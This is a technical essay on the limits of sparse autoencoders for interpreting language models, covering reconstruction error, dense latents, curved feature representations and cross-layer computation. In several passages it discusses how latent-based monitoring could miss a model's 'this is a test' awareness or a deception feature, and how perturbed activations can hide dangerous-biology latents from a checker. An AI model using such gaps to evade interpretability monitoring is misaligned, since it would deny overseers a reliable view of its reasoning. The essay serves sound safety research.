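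$$\text{scores} = G_\ell\big(\hat{X}^{(\ell)} + E^{(\ell)}\big)$$

The proof applies to the sum of the reconstruction $\hat{X}^{(\ell)}$ and the error, but someone who reads the active latents sees only the reconstruction. If a model represents "this is a test" along a direction that the dictionary lacks, that direction ends up in the error. Later layers can still use it, even though no latent is active for it.

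### How long the error is

Researchers usually report how much of the variance a dictionary explains. If $\mu$ is the average residual vector,

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\text{mean of } \|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\text{mean of } \|x-\mu\|^2}$$

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet that left up to 35% of the variance unexplained. This percentage is a ratio of squared lengths, so the typical error can be $\sqrt{0.35} \approx 0.59$ times as long as the centred vector $x-\mu$. For example, a centred vector of length 10 might split into a reconstructed part of length 8.1 and, at right angles to it, an error of length 5.9. Even a dictionary that explains 90% of the variance leaves an error 0.32 times as long as the centred vector.

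Adding latents helped less than it could have, because many of them never activated. The share of these dead latents rose from about 2% in the dictionary with one million latents to 35% in the one with four million and 65% in the largest. The largest dictionary had 32 times as many latents as the smallest, but only about 11 times as many that ever activated. Rarer concepts needed larger dictionaries before they got a latent of their own, so the missing concepts are probably mostly rare ones.

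Better training has largely solved the problem of dead latents. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4, and only 7% were dead (*Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025). They started each latent's encoder and decoder in the same direction and added a loss term that trains dead latents to help reconstruct the error.

Some newer dictionaries explain much more variance, but they use many active latents per token to do it. *Gemma-4-E2B SAE Atlas*, an unreviewed collection of dictionaries for a small Google model, lists one that explains 97% of the variance with an average of 1,151 active latents per token. The model's residual vector has only 1,536 entries, and any 1,536 linearly independent directions can rebuild every such vector exactly, even if the directions don't represent anything meaningful. Gao and colleagues describe the opposite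 extreme, an infinitely wide dictionary with a separate latent for every possible vector. It would reconstruct every vector perfectly with one active latent per token, but it would reveal no structure. Explained variance therefore means little without the size of the dictionary and the number of active latents.

### Splicing a dictionary into GPT-4

Splicing tests the error more directly, because it shows how well the later layers work without the information the dictionary missed. Gao and colleagues spliced their dictionary into GPT-4 five-sixths of the way through the model. GPT-4 then predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. Prediction improves slowly as training compute grows, so a modest loss of accuracy corresponds to a large cut in compute, and the result doesn't mean that the dictionary lost 90% of GPT-4's knowledge. But a developer would hardly regard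 a model trained with a tenth of the compute as equivalent to GPT-4.

On a more common measure, the same dictionary scored 98.2%. This measure compares splicing with replacing the residual vectors by zeros:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{splice}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

Replacing the activations with zeros ruins the model's predictions, so $L_{\text{zero}}$ is very high and even a poor dictionary scores well. Suppose the original loss is 2 and the loss with zeros is 12. A score of 98.2% then means a spliced loss of 2.18. That increase of 0.18 means the model typically gives the correct token about 16% less probability than before, even though it is only 1.8% of the increase caused by zeros.

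*Breaking the Block* (2025) reports some results more favourable to the bottleneck argument. It compares ways of training dictionaries for chat models. The usual method cuts the training text into blocks of fixed length, while the new one keeps each conversation whole. In Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, the new method reduced the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's predictions with and without the dictionary from about 0.002 to 0.000002. So a large part of the damage from splicing in a dictionary can come from how researchers trained it. But in one test on the 7B version of the model, the new method did slightly worse than the usual one. These models are also far smaller than GPT-4, and a KL divergence doesn't convert directly into lost training compute.

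### What averages hide

Explained variance gives the most weight to large, frequent features. Suppose the centred residual vector has an average squared length of 1,000, and a feature for planned deception is active on one token in 10,000, at strength 10. The feature contributes about $100/10{,}000 = 0.01$ to the average, or 0.001% of the variance, so a dictionary without it could still explain 99.99% of the variance. But on a token where the feature is active, leaving it out adds 100 to the squared error, a tenth of the vector's average squared length.

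Splicing loss has the same weakness when researchers average it over ordinary text. If the missing feature raises the loss by 5 on that one token, the average rises by only 0.0005. To find out whether a dictionary keeps what matters in cases of deception, researchers would have to measure splicing loss separately on texts that involve deception.

A large reconstruction error can also have little effect on the model's predictions. End-to-end SAEs learn to preserve the model's output rather than the residual vector, so they can ignore whatever doesn't affect the next-token prediction. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) notes that these dictionaries generally have large reconstruction errors but change the model's predictions little.

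Explained variance can also be misleading in comparisons between models of different sizes. Suppose a larger model's residual vectors have four times the variance of a smaller one's, and the dictionary's squared error doubles. The unexplained share halves even though the error has grown. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), a personal research log, reports that in middle layers, with the number of active latents fixed, explained variance can look better in larger models because their activations vary more, while the spliced models behave less like the originals. It recommends judging dictionaries mainly by their effect on behaviour, and doesn't claim a general scaling law.

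### Comparing the error with random changes

In 2024 the interpretability researcher Wes Gurnee found that reconstruction errors in GPT-2 small don't behave like random noise. He replaced residual vectors either with their reconstructions or with random points equally far from the originals. The reconstructions changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much, measured by KL divergence. The gap remained when he replaced the vector at only one token, so it didn't come from errors accumulating across positions. The damage varied widely between tokens, with many reconstructions about as harmless as a random change and many others far worse.

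Lee and Heimersheim confirmed the result but questioned the comparison. Gurnee's random points were spread equally in all directions, while real residual vectors vary much more in some directions than in others. A random step therefore mostly goes in directions the model rarely uses. Lee and Heimersheim instead moved the original vector in the direction of the difference between two other residual vectors from real text. If the model represents features as directions, this difference is a mixture of real features.

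Such steps did much more damage than Gurnee's random ones, and generally about as much as the dictionary's errors. The damage was nearly equal at layer 6, but the match varied considerably between layers. Lee and Heimersheim conclude that, by this comparison, the errors are not abnormally harmful. But an error that does as much harm as a random mixture of real features is not confined to directions the model ignores, so someone who reads only the latents still misses some of what affects the model.

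### The predictable part of the error

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, asked how much of the error is made of features that the dictionary hasn't learned yet. They looked for the matrix $B$ that best predicts the error from the residual vector, and wrote

$$e = Bx + r$$

where $r$ is whatever the matrix can't predict. If the dictionary lacks a feature with direction $d$ and strength $a$, the error contains $a\,d$. As long as $d$ is almost perpendicular to the other active features, a dot product with $x$ recovers $a$, so a matrix can predict this part of the error. Missing features should therefore show up mainly in $Bx$.

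"Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders" tested dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 on about 247,000 residual vectors. A matrix fitted to predict a dictionary's error from the residual vector explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the dictionary. In the middle layers of Gemma 2, larger dictionaries left a smaller predictable part, as one would expect if they were learning missing features. With the number of active latents fixed, the unpredictable part stayed about the same size in those layers across a wide range of dictionary sizes, but it shrank somewhat in other layers.

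A poor encoder is not the main cause of the unpredictable part. The encoder tests each latent only once and can miss a better combination, so Engels and colleagues replaced it with a slower search over the same latents. The search reduced the total unexplained variance by 3–5% but left the unpredictable part almost unchanged. Some of that part may come from features that aren't sparse or that need more than one direction.

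They also trained new SAEs on each part of the error. The SAE for the unpredictable part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the predictable part, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. These differences are small, but they fit the idea that the unpredictable part contains fewer missing features.

Both parts affect the model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues added either one back to the reconstruction, the loss recovered roughly in proportion to that part's size. But this doesn't show that the unpredictable part, $r$, contains concepts. If the dictionary introduces meaningless distortion into the reconstruction $\hat{x} = x - Bx - r$, adding $r$ back removes it. The loss would therefore recover even if $r$ contained no information about what the model represents.

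They also found that when a small dictionary reconstructs a token badly, a large one usually does too. A researcher can therefore use a small dictionary, which takes less compute, to find the texts that a large one is likely to reconstruct badly.

### A plural subject in Gemma 2

A preliminary study of Gemma 2 2B shows what a dictionary's errors can contain in one task. After "The girls that the assistants hate", the model must choose a plural verb to agree with "girls". The study used dictionaries throughout the model and kept error nodes, as Marks and colleagues do, so the researchers could change the latents and the errors independently.

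At the last token, the researchers replaced the errors in the residual stream with their averages over many prompts, in all but the last two layers. Faithfulness fell to 0.13, compared with 1 for the full model. They then kept these averages but restored a few latents to their values in an ordinary run. Restoring 25 latents in each of layers 18 and 19 raised faithfulness to about 0.8, and restoring only three per layer from layer 16 to layer 21 brought back full performance. The researchers had expected a single latent for plural subjects in layer 18 to be enough, but restoring it alone had no effect.

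Replacing the errors in four neighbouring layers at a time did the most damage in layers 14 to 17 and very little from layer 18 upwards. One plausible explanation is that the errors in layers 14 to 17 carry information about the plural subject, which the dictionaries can represent only from about layer 18. If so, someone reading the last token at layer 16 could miss information that is easy to find at layer 19, even though the residual vector at layer 16 already contains it.

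The researchers suspect cross-layer superposition, in which several layers each contribute part of a feature that no dictionary captures until it is complete. The experiment can't confirm this, because restoring the later latents supplies the result of the earlier computation, whatever it was, without showing what the errors contained. The errors might hold ordinary features that the dictionaries missed, or leaving them out might disrupt the layers above. The study also covers only one grammatical task and excludes about two-thirds of the prompts because the model's confidence in the right answer was too low.

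The same researchers trained linear probes on the errors of a dictionary at layer 19. The probes could tell whether a statement such as "The city of Baku is in Ukraine" was true, so the error isn't pure noise. At first they did better than probes on the full residual vector, but that advantage disappeared when the researchers used a better training method. Probes on the reconstruction were also accurate, so the dictionary had not lost this information.

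### Bounds on the error for reworded text

All these tests measure the error on a sample of text, and a dictionary could do worse on text outside the sample. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to bound the error mathematically for a whole set of inputs. They studied SAEs and transcoders, which imitate an MLP sublayer instead of rebuilding one vector, and called both interpretable replacement networks. An SAE meets their standard for a set of residual vectors $\mathcal{H}$ if

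$$\max_k \big|x_k - \hat{x}_k\big| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } x \in \mathcal{H}$$

where $k$ runs over the entries of the vector. No entry of the reconstruction may be off by more than $\delta$.

To build the set, they took a sentence, replaced words with synonyms and recorded the residual vectors at a later word. They then drew a box around these vectors, using the lowest and highest values of each entry as its limits. A verification program calculated an upper bound on the error anywhere in the box, and a separate search tried to find the largest error there. The true worst case lies between the largest error found and the upper bound.

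For GPT-2's SAE at layer 1, the program typically guaranteed an error below 1 in every entry, but the bounds were much weaker in later layers. The errors found by the search also grew with depth, so the weaker bounds aren't just due to the verification program. The researchers saw the same trend in the SAEs for the other models they tested. This is a problem for the bottleneck argument, which depends on reading a layer deep enough for the model to have made useful concepts explicit.

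Retraining the SAE at layer 6 of GPT-2 to keep its errors small throughout such boxes lowered the guaranteed bound by about 90%. It also cut the average number of active latents from 74 to 14, though reconstruction of the unchanged sentences became slightly worse. The typical bound was still about 50 for a single entry. Lee and Heimersheim found that two residual vectors at that layer are about 82 apart on average. The retrained dictionary's actual errors may be much smaller than the bound, but the guarantee still allows an error comparable to the distance between two unrelated vectors.

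Ladner and Althoff also show that the list of active latents can change when the wording changes slightly. For Gemma 2 2B, they started with a request to "culture a sample" with laboratory equipment, where four of the eight strongest latents had biological labels. They replaced "someone" with "somebody", drew a box around the resulting vectors, and searched the box for a vector that would suppress those four latents. They found one that dropped all four out of the top eight. Someone checking the latents for dangerous biology might then let the request through.

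However, the search produced a residual vector, not a sentence, and a box in thousands of dimensions contains many points that no text would produce. A change in the active latents isn't necessarily a reconstruction error either, because the residual vector has changed too and the model may be representing something else. Ladner and Althoff acknowledge this problem. In their tests on GPT-2, the model's own prediction changed after 21% of the one-word replacements. The bound on $\delta$ is more relevant to the third premise, because it compares each reconstruction with the vector it should match.

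They add that a dictionary with a small reconstruction error can still be incomplete. If it has too few latents, it may never represent an unsafe feature, and if that feature is weak, the error could still be small.

### Whether better dictionaries will remove the error

Defenders of the bottleneck argument can reply that dictionaries are still improving. Gao and colleagues found that the error falls predictably as dictionaries grow. With $n$ latents in total and $k$ active per token, they fitted the unexplained share of the variance in GPT-4's residual stream with a formula of the form

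$$L(n,k) = (\text{a part that shrinks as } n \text{ grows}) + e^{-1.32 - 0.085 \ln k}$$

The last term doesn't depend on $n$. With 128 active latents it is about 0.18, so even an infinitely large dictionary would leave about 18% of the variance unexplained. With 512 active latents, the figure is 16%. These figures are extrapolations, so the true limits may differ. Another fit in the same work, based on training compute, has a floor of 9%. Gao and colleagues had not expected a floor, but including one made both fits substantially better.

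Language models are also growing, and Gao and colleagues found that larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error when the number of active latents was fixed. Adding latents also reduced the error more slowly in larger models. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released SAEs for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The widest SAEs have about a million latents for both the smallest and the largest model. If the pattern in GPT-4's family holds for Gemma, a million latents will leave more unexplained in the largest model than in the smallest.

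Defenders can also argue that the remaining error is noise the rest of the model doesn't need, which may be true of some of it but is unlikely to be true of all of it. Gao and colleagues suggest unstructured noise in the residual vectors as one explanation for the floor, and the part of the error that Engels and colleagues couldn't predict might be a distortion created by the dictionary. But the predictable part shrank as dictionaries learned more features, which suggests that it had contained features. The errors in GPT-2 also affected predictions much more than noise spread evenly over all directions did.

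A better defence is that anyone who can run the dictionary has both $x$ and $\hat{x}$, and so can calculate the error $e$ at every token. An auditor could flag the tokens with unusually large errors and examine them another way, such as with a probe on the full residual vector. This would help most where the dictionary fails badly, and least where it misses a weak feature whose absence barely changes the size of the error.

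Researchers can also check whether a particular behaviour depends on the error. If the model behaves the same way on a text after splicing, the later layers didn't need the error for that behaviour. Caples and colleagues left out the errors at four layers of Gemma 9B and still recovered much of the model's performance on their tasks. An active latent with a well-tested label is good evidence that the model represents the concept, however large the error is. An inactive latent is weaker evidence that the concept is absent, because the model may represent it in the part of the vector that the dictionary left out.

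## Representations that are not sparse

A sparse dictionary suits a residual vector that is a sum of a few directions from a large set. Some quantities in the residual stream don't fit this description because they are present at every token, and some features don't fit because they take up several dimensions, so no single direction represents them. Both are a problem for the third premise, because a dictionary may reconstruct them only in an unreadable form, or not at all.

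### A quantity that is always present

Suppose a model tracks its position in a sentence by adding a direction $d$ to the stream at strength $p$, where $p$ runs from 1 to 9. A single latent for this direction would be active on every token, with an average activation of 5, so the sparsity penalty in Templeton and colleagues' loss would add an average of $5\lambda$ per token. A latent for a rare concept, active at strength 5 on one token in 1,000, would add an average of only $0.005\lambda$.

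The dictionary's offset $c$ can reduce this cost, because the loss doesn't penalize it. If the offset supplies the average position, $5d$, the latents have to supply only $p - 5$, which runs from −4 to 4. ReLU doesn't allow negative activations, so this takes two latents with opposite directions, one active at positions 6 to 9 and the other at positions 1 to 4. The average penalty falls to

$$\frac{4+3+2+1+0+1+2+3+4}{9}\,\lambda \approx 2.2\lambda$$

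and the reconstruction is just as good. The cheaper dictionary therefore has two latents for one quantity.

A TopK dictionary has no such penalty, but latents that are always active count toward its limit of $k$ active latents per token. If $k$ is 64 and the stream holds 40 quantities that are always present, only 24 latents are left for whatever is specific to the text.

Latents like these are also hard to label. A position latent would activate most strongly at the ends of long sentences on any subject. Even with the right label, a reader needs to know the latent's value, because knowing only that it is active gives very little information when it is active on almost half of all tokens.

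### Dense latents in Gemma 2

Real dictionaries contain many dense latents, which some researchers have treated as a fault and tried to remove by changing the training. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether training creates dense latents, which they defined as those active on more than 10% of tokens.

In one experiment, researchers took an SAE for the last layer of Gemma 2 2B and found the subspace that its dense latents span. They removed this subspace from the residual vectors and trained a new SAE on what remained, which learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace of an equal number of ordinary latents, dense latents formed as before. The result was the same for dictionaries of about 16,000 and 33,000 latents, and longer training didn't reduce the number of dense latents.

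This is good evidence that the dense latents reconstruct something in the stream, but not that each one matches something the model uses. Sun and colleagues note that dense latents could together span the right subspace without lining up with the model's own directions, and that some may be noisy mixtures of sparse features. Training settings can also affect how many dense latents a dictionary learns. Gao and colleagues found that dictionaries for GPT-2 small, whose residual vector has 768 entries, began to learn many dense latents at around 256 active latents per token, and learned more at 512. With so many active latents allowed, a dictionary can reconstruct the stream well by learning the directions that explain the most variance and using them on every token.

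As in the position example, dense latents tend to come in opposite pairs. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens had a partner whose encoder and decoder directions were nearly opposite to their own. Sun and colleagues found this in both GPT-2 and Gemma, and with two types of SAE. They also identified six kinds of dense latent in Gemma.

| Kind | What it follows | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation with that distance stronger than 0.4 |
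| Context binding | The topic under discussion | Changing the latent changes the topic of the continuation |
| Entropy | How uncertain the model's prediction is | Removing one pair makes the prediction more certain |
| Output letters | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 tokens it most promotes or suppresses share a first letter |
| Part of speech | Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | This grouping predicts many of the latents in early layers fairly well |
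| Principal component | The direction along which residual vectors vary most | Cosine similarity above 0.75 with that direction |

The usual way of labelling latents, reading the texts that activate them, fails here because it can't reveal how latents such as the entropy pair work. These two lie along directions that the model's last matrix maps to nearly zero, so they hardly favour any token directly. But they make the residual vector longer, and the final normalisation then shrinks everything else in it, which makes the prediction less certain. When Sun and colleagues held the normalisation fixed, removing the pair had much less effect.

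The context-binding latents are even harder to interpret, because they may have no fixed meaning. One pair in layer 12 separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues pushed the model towards one latent of a pair and had a judge model pick which latent's examples the continuation resembled. For the eleven pairs that worked best, the judge couldn't match the continuation to either latent in 2–5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 53–80% of cases when they came from other texts. The latents might still stand for some general property that is hard to describe. But if they bind to whatever the text is about, someone with a list of labels could see that the topic had changed without learning what it was.

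Sun and colleagues say they have explained less than half of the dense latents. They ran the removal experiment only on the last layer, which has more dense latents than the middle layers, where most one-layer readings take place.

### One direction with most of the variance

In many models, a single direction accounts for most of the variance in the residual stream. This direction comes from massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few entries of the vector, mostly at a few tokens. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that it accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models.

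A TopK dictionary can rebuild it in many equally good ways. For example, if the dominant part of a vector is $(10, 0)$, then

$$(10, 0) = 10 \cdot (1, 0) = 8.33 \cdot (0.6, 0.8) + 8.33 \cdot (0.6, -0.8)$$

Both versions are exact up to rounding, so the random starting point of training can determine which one the dictionary learns. In the second version, the parts of the two latents outside the dominant direction cancel. Switching off one latent leaves $(5, 6.67)$ or $(5, -6.67)$, which adds a large error in an unrelated direction.

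This makes some latents look important when they mean nothing individually. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much switching them off harmed the model's predictions. In five of the models, an average of more than 43 of the top 50 latents had no match in a dictionary from another training run, compared with at most 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. Removing only the part of each top latent outside the dominant direction caused 88–100% of the damage in the four models they tested.

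A penalty on the size of activations helps in this case, because the second version above has a total activation of 16.7 and the first has 10. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to a TopK dictionary for GPT-2, the share of top latents that recurred between runs rose from 6% to 95%. They also subtracted the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards, which had a similar effect in all the affected models. Their Gemma 2 dictionaries were much less affected to begin with, so the problem probably doesn't undermine the results of Sun and colleagues.

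The dominant direction also inflates explained variance. Delisle and Tan's dictionaries for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction. Several public collections of dictionaries largely avoid this problem, some because their developers normalised the vectors or left out the extreme ones.

### A dense path beside the dictionary

Subtracting one direction before training is a simple case of a more general idea, which is to give the dense part of the stream a route of its own. At ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, Deng, Jin and colleagues, in *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, proposed adding a small linear path beside the SAE. The reconstruction then has the form

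$$\hat{x} = c + U V x + \sum_n f_n d_n$$

The matrix $V$ reduces the residual vector to a few numbers, and $U$ expands them again. These numbers can all be nonzero on every token. Deng and colleagues used 24 numbers for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, whose residual vector has 2,304 entries.

The path cut the number of dense latents by up to 84%. With the same number of active latents, the dictionary also scored better on tests of whether a few latents can identify a concept and whether changing them affects only that concept. This held for two types of SAE. The path mostly absorbed the directions with the most variance and the entries with unusually large values.

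Removing what the path had absorbed multiplied the model's cross-entropy by 7.5. Removing the 24 directions with the most variance, which are almost the same directions, multiplied it by only 2.8. The larger figure is hard to interpret. If the original cross-entropy were 2, it would become 15, which is worse than the 12.5 from giving equal probability to all of the roughly 256,000 tokens in the vocabulary. The removal may push the residual vectors into a region that later layers can't handle, in which case the increase doesn't measure how much information those directions carry.

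In a more informative test, Deng and colleagues classified questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many academic subjects, by topic. Accuracy was 98.7%, and it fell to chance when they removed the absorbed part. Switching off the 2,048 sparse latents most closely related to the topics barely changed accuracy. Someone who tried to remove a topic by switching off its latents would have failed, and might have concluded that the model doesn't represent the topic in this layer.

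Deng and colleagues call the absorbed part a computational scaffold. Their path locates it but doesn't explain it. The 24 numbers have no labels, and no particular choice of them is correct. For any invertible matrix $R$ of the right size,

$$U V = (U R^{-1})(R V)$$

so a path with entirely different numbers gives the same output. A reader who looks only at the sparse latents would see a cleaner dictionary but could miss the topic of the text, because the path now carries much of that information. For coverage, the path is like the error nodes in circuits. It keeps the model working, but nobody can read it yet.

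Locating the dense part is still useful because twenty-four dimensions are few enough to study closely. Researchers might start with tests like those Sun and colleagues used for position, entropy and topic.

### Features that need several dimensions

The days of the week form a cycle. Suppose a model places them at equal distances around a circle, with Monday at $(1, 0)$, Tuesday at $(0.62, 0.78)$ and so on to Sunday at $(0.62, -0.78)$. The first entry alone can't separate Tuesday from Sunday, and no other single direction can capture the cycle either. With two dimensions, the model can move any day one step forward by rotating its vector about 51 degrees.

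Engels, Michaud and colleagues found a circular arrangement of the days of the week in language models. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, report the same for Llama-3.1-8B, along with curved arrangements of ages, temperatures and colours. They call these manifolds, meaning curves or surfaces that take up only a few dimensions. When they moved the residual vector gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the model's predictions changed smoothly, which suggests that the model uses the arrangement.

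Features like these are compatible with a linear residual stream under the right definition of "linear". *Toy Models of Superposition* defined a linear representation as one in which each feature has its own direction. In a July 2024 update from Anthropic, Chris Olah wrote that this had mixed up two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly. He kept only the second, meaning that features combine by addition and that a feature becomes more intense as its vector gets longer. A circle of days satisfies both conditions, with the vector's angle representing the day and its length representing the intensity.

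Olah thought that most interpretability methods could adapt to such features with little change. Probes can do so easily, because each point on the circle has its own direction and a probe for Tuesday needs only that one. But a dictionary has to divide the whole circle among a limited number of latents, and nothing about the circle makes one division better than another.

A dictionary could represent the seven days with four latents, along the two axes and their opposites. Each day is then an exact combination of one or two latents, with an average total activation of 1.27. The dictionary could also use one latent per day, with a total activation of 1. This has a lower sparsity penalty, so training favours it if there are enough latents. The labels would be easy to understand, but a list of seven separate latents doesn't show that the days form a cycle.

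SAE training can divide a curve into far more pieces than its meaning requires. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained small SAEs on points from a continuous circle. With more latents, each one covered a smaller arc, and the loss kept falling slowly until there were dozens of latents.

This could leave fewer latents for rare concepts. If a dictionary gives $n_i$ latents to feature $i$, which is present on a share $p_i$ of tokens, Michaud and colleagues write the total loss as

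$$\sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i)$$

where $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss when the feature is present. Suppose a curve appears on 1% of tokens and one more latent reduces the loss there by 0.0001. The average gain is one in a million. A first latent for a concept that appears on one token in ten million might reduce the loss there by 0.9, but the average gain is only 0.09 in a million. The extra latent for the curve wins, and the rare concept gets none. In one simulation with a single curve of this kind, a dictionary with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

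Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real dictionaries behave like this. When they let the points on their toy shapes vary in strength as well as angle, the SAEs divided the shapes less finely and the loss levelled off early. Real features probably vary in strength too, so the problem may be much smaller in practice.

### A curve that counts characters

The best-studied curve of this kind is in Claude 3.5 Haiku. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) investigates how the model predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model has to track how many characters are in the current line, although it receives text as tokens.

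The model represents the character count in several dimensions, even though a linear probe after layer 1, which reads a single direction, predicted the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, where 1 is perfect. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual vectors after layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance. Fitting all 150 counts along one direction would require very long vectors or leave neighbouring counts too close together. The curve also lets an attention head compare the count with the line width by rotating one to match the other.

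They checked that the model uses these six dimensions. Removing them had a large effect on predictions only when the next token was a new line. Replacing their values with the averages for a different count changed whether the model started a new line.

This study used a crosscoder with 10 million latents, not an SAE at one layer, but it shows how sparse latents can divide such a curve. Ten latents covered the range of counts. One was active at about 35 to 55 characters, for example, and another at about 45 to 65. For most counts, two neighbouring latents were active, and their relative strengths showed where the count lay between them. Together the ten reconstructed the curve closely, with slight kinks near each latent's direction.

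Someone who looked at these latents one at a time could easily miss that they are related. The passages that activate the latent for 35 to 55 characters might come from an email, a court ruling and a computer program, with nothing in common except the position in the line. A plausible label would be "middle of a line", and another latent in the family might be labeled with the kind of document that happened to dominate its examples. To find all ten, Gurnee and colleagues had to average every latent's activation at each character count, so they already had to suspect that the count mattered.

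They describe the result as a complexity tax, because the dictionary breaks one simple object into many interacting pieces. But they also credit the dictionary with the discovery. They first tried probing and patching without it and made little progress, partly because they were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly.

### Keeping the curve and hiding its form

Defenders of dictionaries can reply that none of this loses information, a point Bhalla and colleagues make themselves. If a dictionary reconstructs the residual vectors well, its activations must preserve their geometry, so what matters is whether the activations organise that geometry in a way people can use.

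They distinguish two good ways for an SAE to represent a curve. In the first, a small fixed group of latents spans the subspace that contains the whole curve, and the same latents are active at every point on it. In the second, which they call tiling, each latent covers one stretch of the curve, as in the character count. They found that real SAEs do neither cleanly. Their latents cover stretches of varying width that overlap a lot, which Bhalla and colleagues call dilution. In tests on artificial data with known curves, the first solution appeared only when the number of active latents was close to the right value. Too few active latents split the curves among unrelated latents, and too many produced dilution.

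The shape can sometimes be recovered afterwards. Bhalla and colleagues fitted a statistical model of which latents tend to be active together and which tend to exclude each other. On artificial data, the method grouped the latents correctly and recovered the shapes without any labels. In a real model, it found known curves and new ones. They report that looking for latents with similar directions isn't enough. They consider any search of this kind unreliable when latents have mixed roles, but know of no better method.

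So the reply is right that the dictionary preserves the information, to the extent that its reconstruction is accurate, but interpretability is lost. This is still a serious loss for the bottleneck argument, because the dictionary was trained to make the information readable.

When a model represents a quantity along a curve, a latent can be inactive while the model still represents that quantity. For example, when the character count rises from 40 to 60, the latent for 35 to 55 switches off, although the model is still counting. If a model used a similar curve to represent how strongly it suspected that it was being tested, the latent for mild suspicion could switch off as the suspicion grew.

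## Computation inside and between layers

If a standard transformer had a perfect dictionary, read at every token position, the first three premises of the bottleneck argument would hold. Only the fourth premise, that knowing what crosses a layer is enough to know what the model does, would still be in doubt.

This dictionary would show the prompt itself at the first layer and little more than the next word at the last. No layer in between adds information about the text, and the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues implies that standard transformers almost never lose any. Layer 40 therefore differs from layer 1 only in the form of the information. The model's computation is this change of form, but a dictionary describes the form at only one layer.

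### A comparison between two reports

Suppose a model reads an emergency report. The user may say that it is only a drill, and a system log may say so too. Let $a$ be 1 if the user says it and 0 otherwise, and let $b$ be the same for the log. Both features cross layer 20, each along its own direction. The MLP in layer 21 then computes their exclusive-or, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. It needs two neurons:

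$$n_1 = \text{ReLU}(a - b), \qquad n_2 = \text{ReLU}(b - a), \qquad c = n_1 + n_2$$

The MLP writes $c$ to the stream along a new direction, "the reports disagree". In layer 24, another neuron responds to that direction. It adds "ask for confirmation" to the stream and subtracts the disagreement, which erases it. Perfect dictionaries at three layers would have these latents active:

| User says drill | Log says drill | After layer 20 | After layer 22 | After layer 25 |
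|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | user | user, disagreement | user, ask |
| no | yes | log | log, disagreement | log, ask |
| yes | yes | user, log | user, log | user, log |
| no | no | none | none | none |

Only the dictionary after layer 22 shows that the model compares the reports. At layer 20, a reader finds the two statements but no comparison, and at layer 25, the statements and the decision but not the reason for it. From the first row alone, a reader can't tell whether the model asks for confirmation because the reports disagree or because it always does so when a user mentions a drill.

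More prompts would help. There are 16 possible rules for turning two yes-or-no features into a yes-or-no decision. Each row of the table eliminates half of the remaining rules, so all four rows leave exactly one. But the reader must first suspect these two features, and 300 active latents form 44,850 pairs.

A better dictionary at layer 20 would not help. An SAE's encoder tests for each latent with a weighted sum plus an offset, $p(a,b) = ua + vb + w$, and for any such sum

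$$p(1,0) + p(0,1) = p(1,1) + p(0,0)$$

If the latent is active whenever the reports disagree, both terms on the left are positive. At least one term on the right must then be positive too, so the latent is also active in at least one case where the reports agree. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). It also applies to linear probes. A nonlinear probe could get the right answer at layer 20, but only by comparing the reports itself, which it could do even if the model never does.

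### Work that leaves nothing in the stream

The MLP in layer 21 could also compute the exclusive-or in another way:

$$m_1 = \text{ReLU}(a+b), \qquad m_2 = \text{ReLU}(a+b-1), \qquad c = m_1 - 2m_2$$

When both reports mention a drill, $m_1$ is 2, the number of reports that mention one, and $m_2$ is 1. Both neurons are active, but their outputs cancel, so the MLP adds nothing to the stream. No dictionary on the stream, at any layer, could show the count in $m_1$.

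The two versions write the same value in all four rows of the table, so even with dictionaries directly below and above the MLP, we could not tell them apart on those prompts. They would differ if both statements were ambiguous. With $a$ and $b$ each at 0.5, the first version would write 0 and the second would write 1, so one model would carry on and the other would ask for confirmation. Someone with the weights could predict this difference, but only by studying the MLP as well as the stream.

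### Features spread over several layers

The disagreement in this example comes from a single MLP, but real features may not have a single source. Templeton and colleagues believe that many features in large models are in cross-layer superposition. It often makes no difference to a model's predictions whether the 17th MLP writes a feature or the 18th, so training can spread the feature across both. They suspect that this happens even in fairly small models and gets worse with size.

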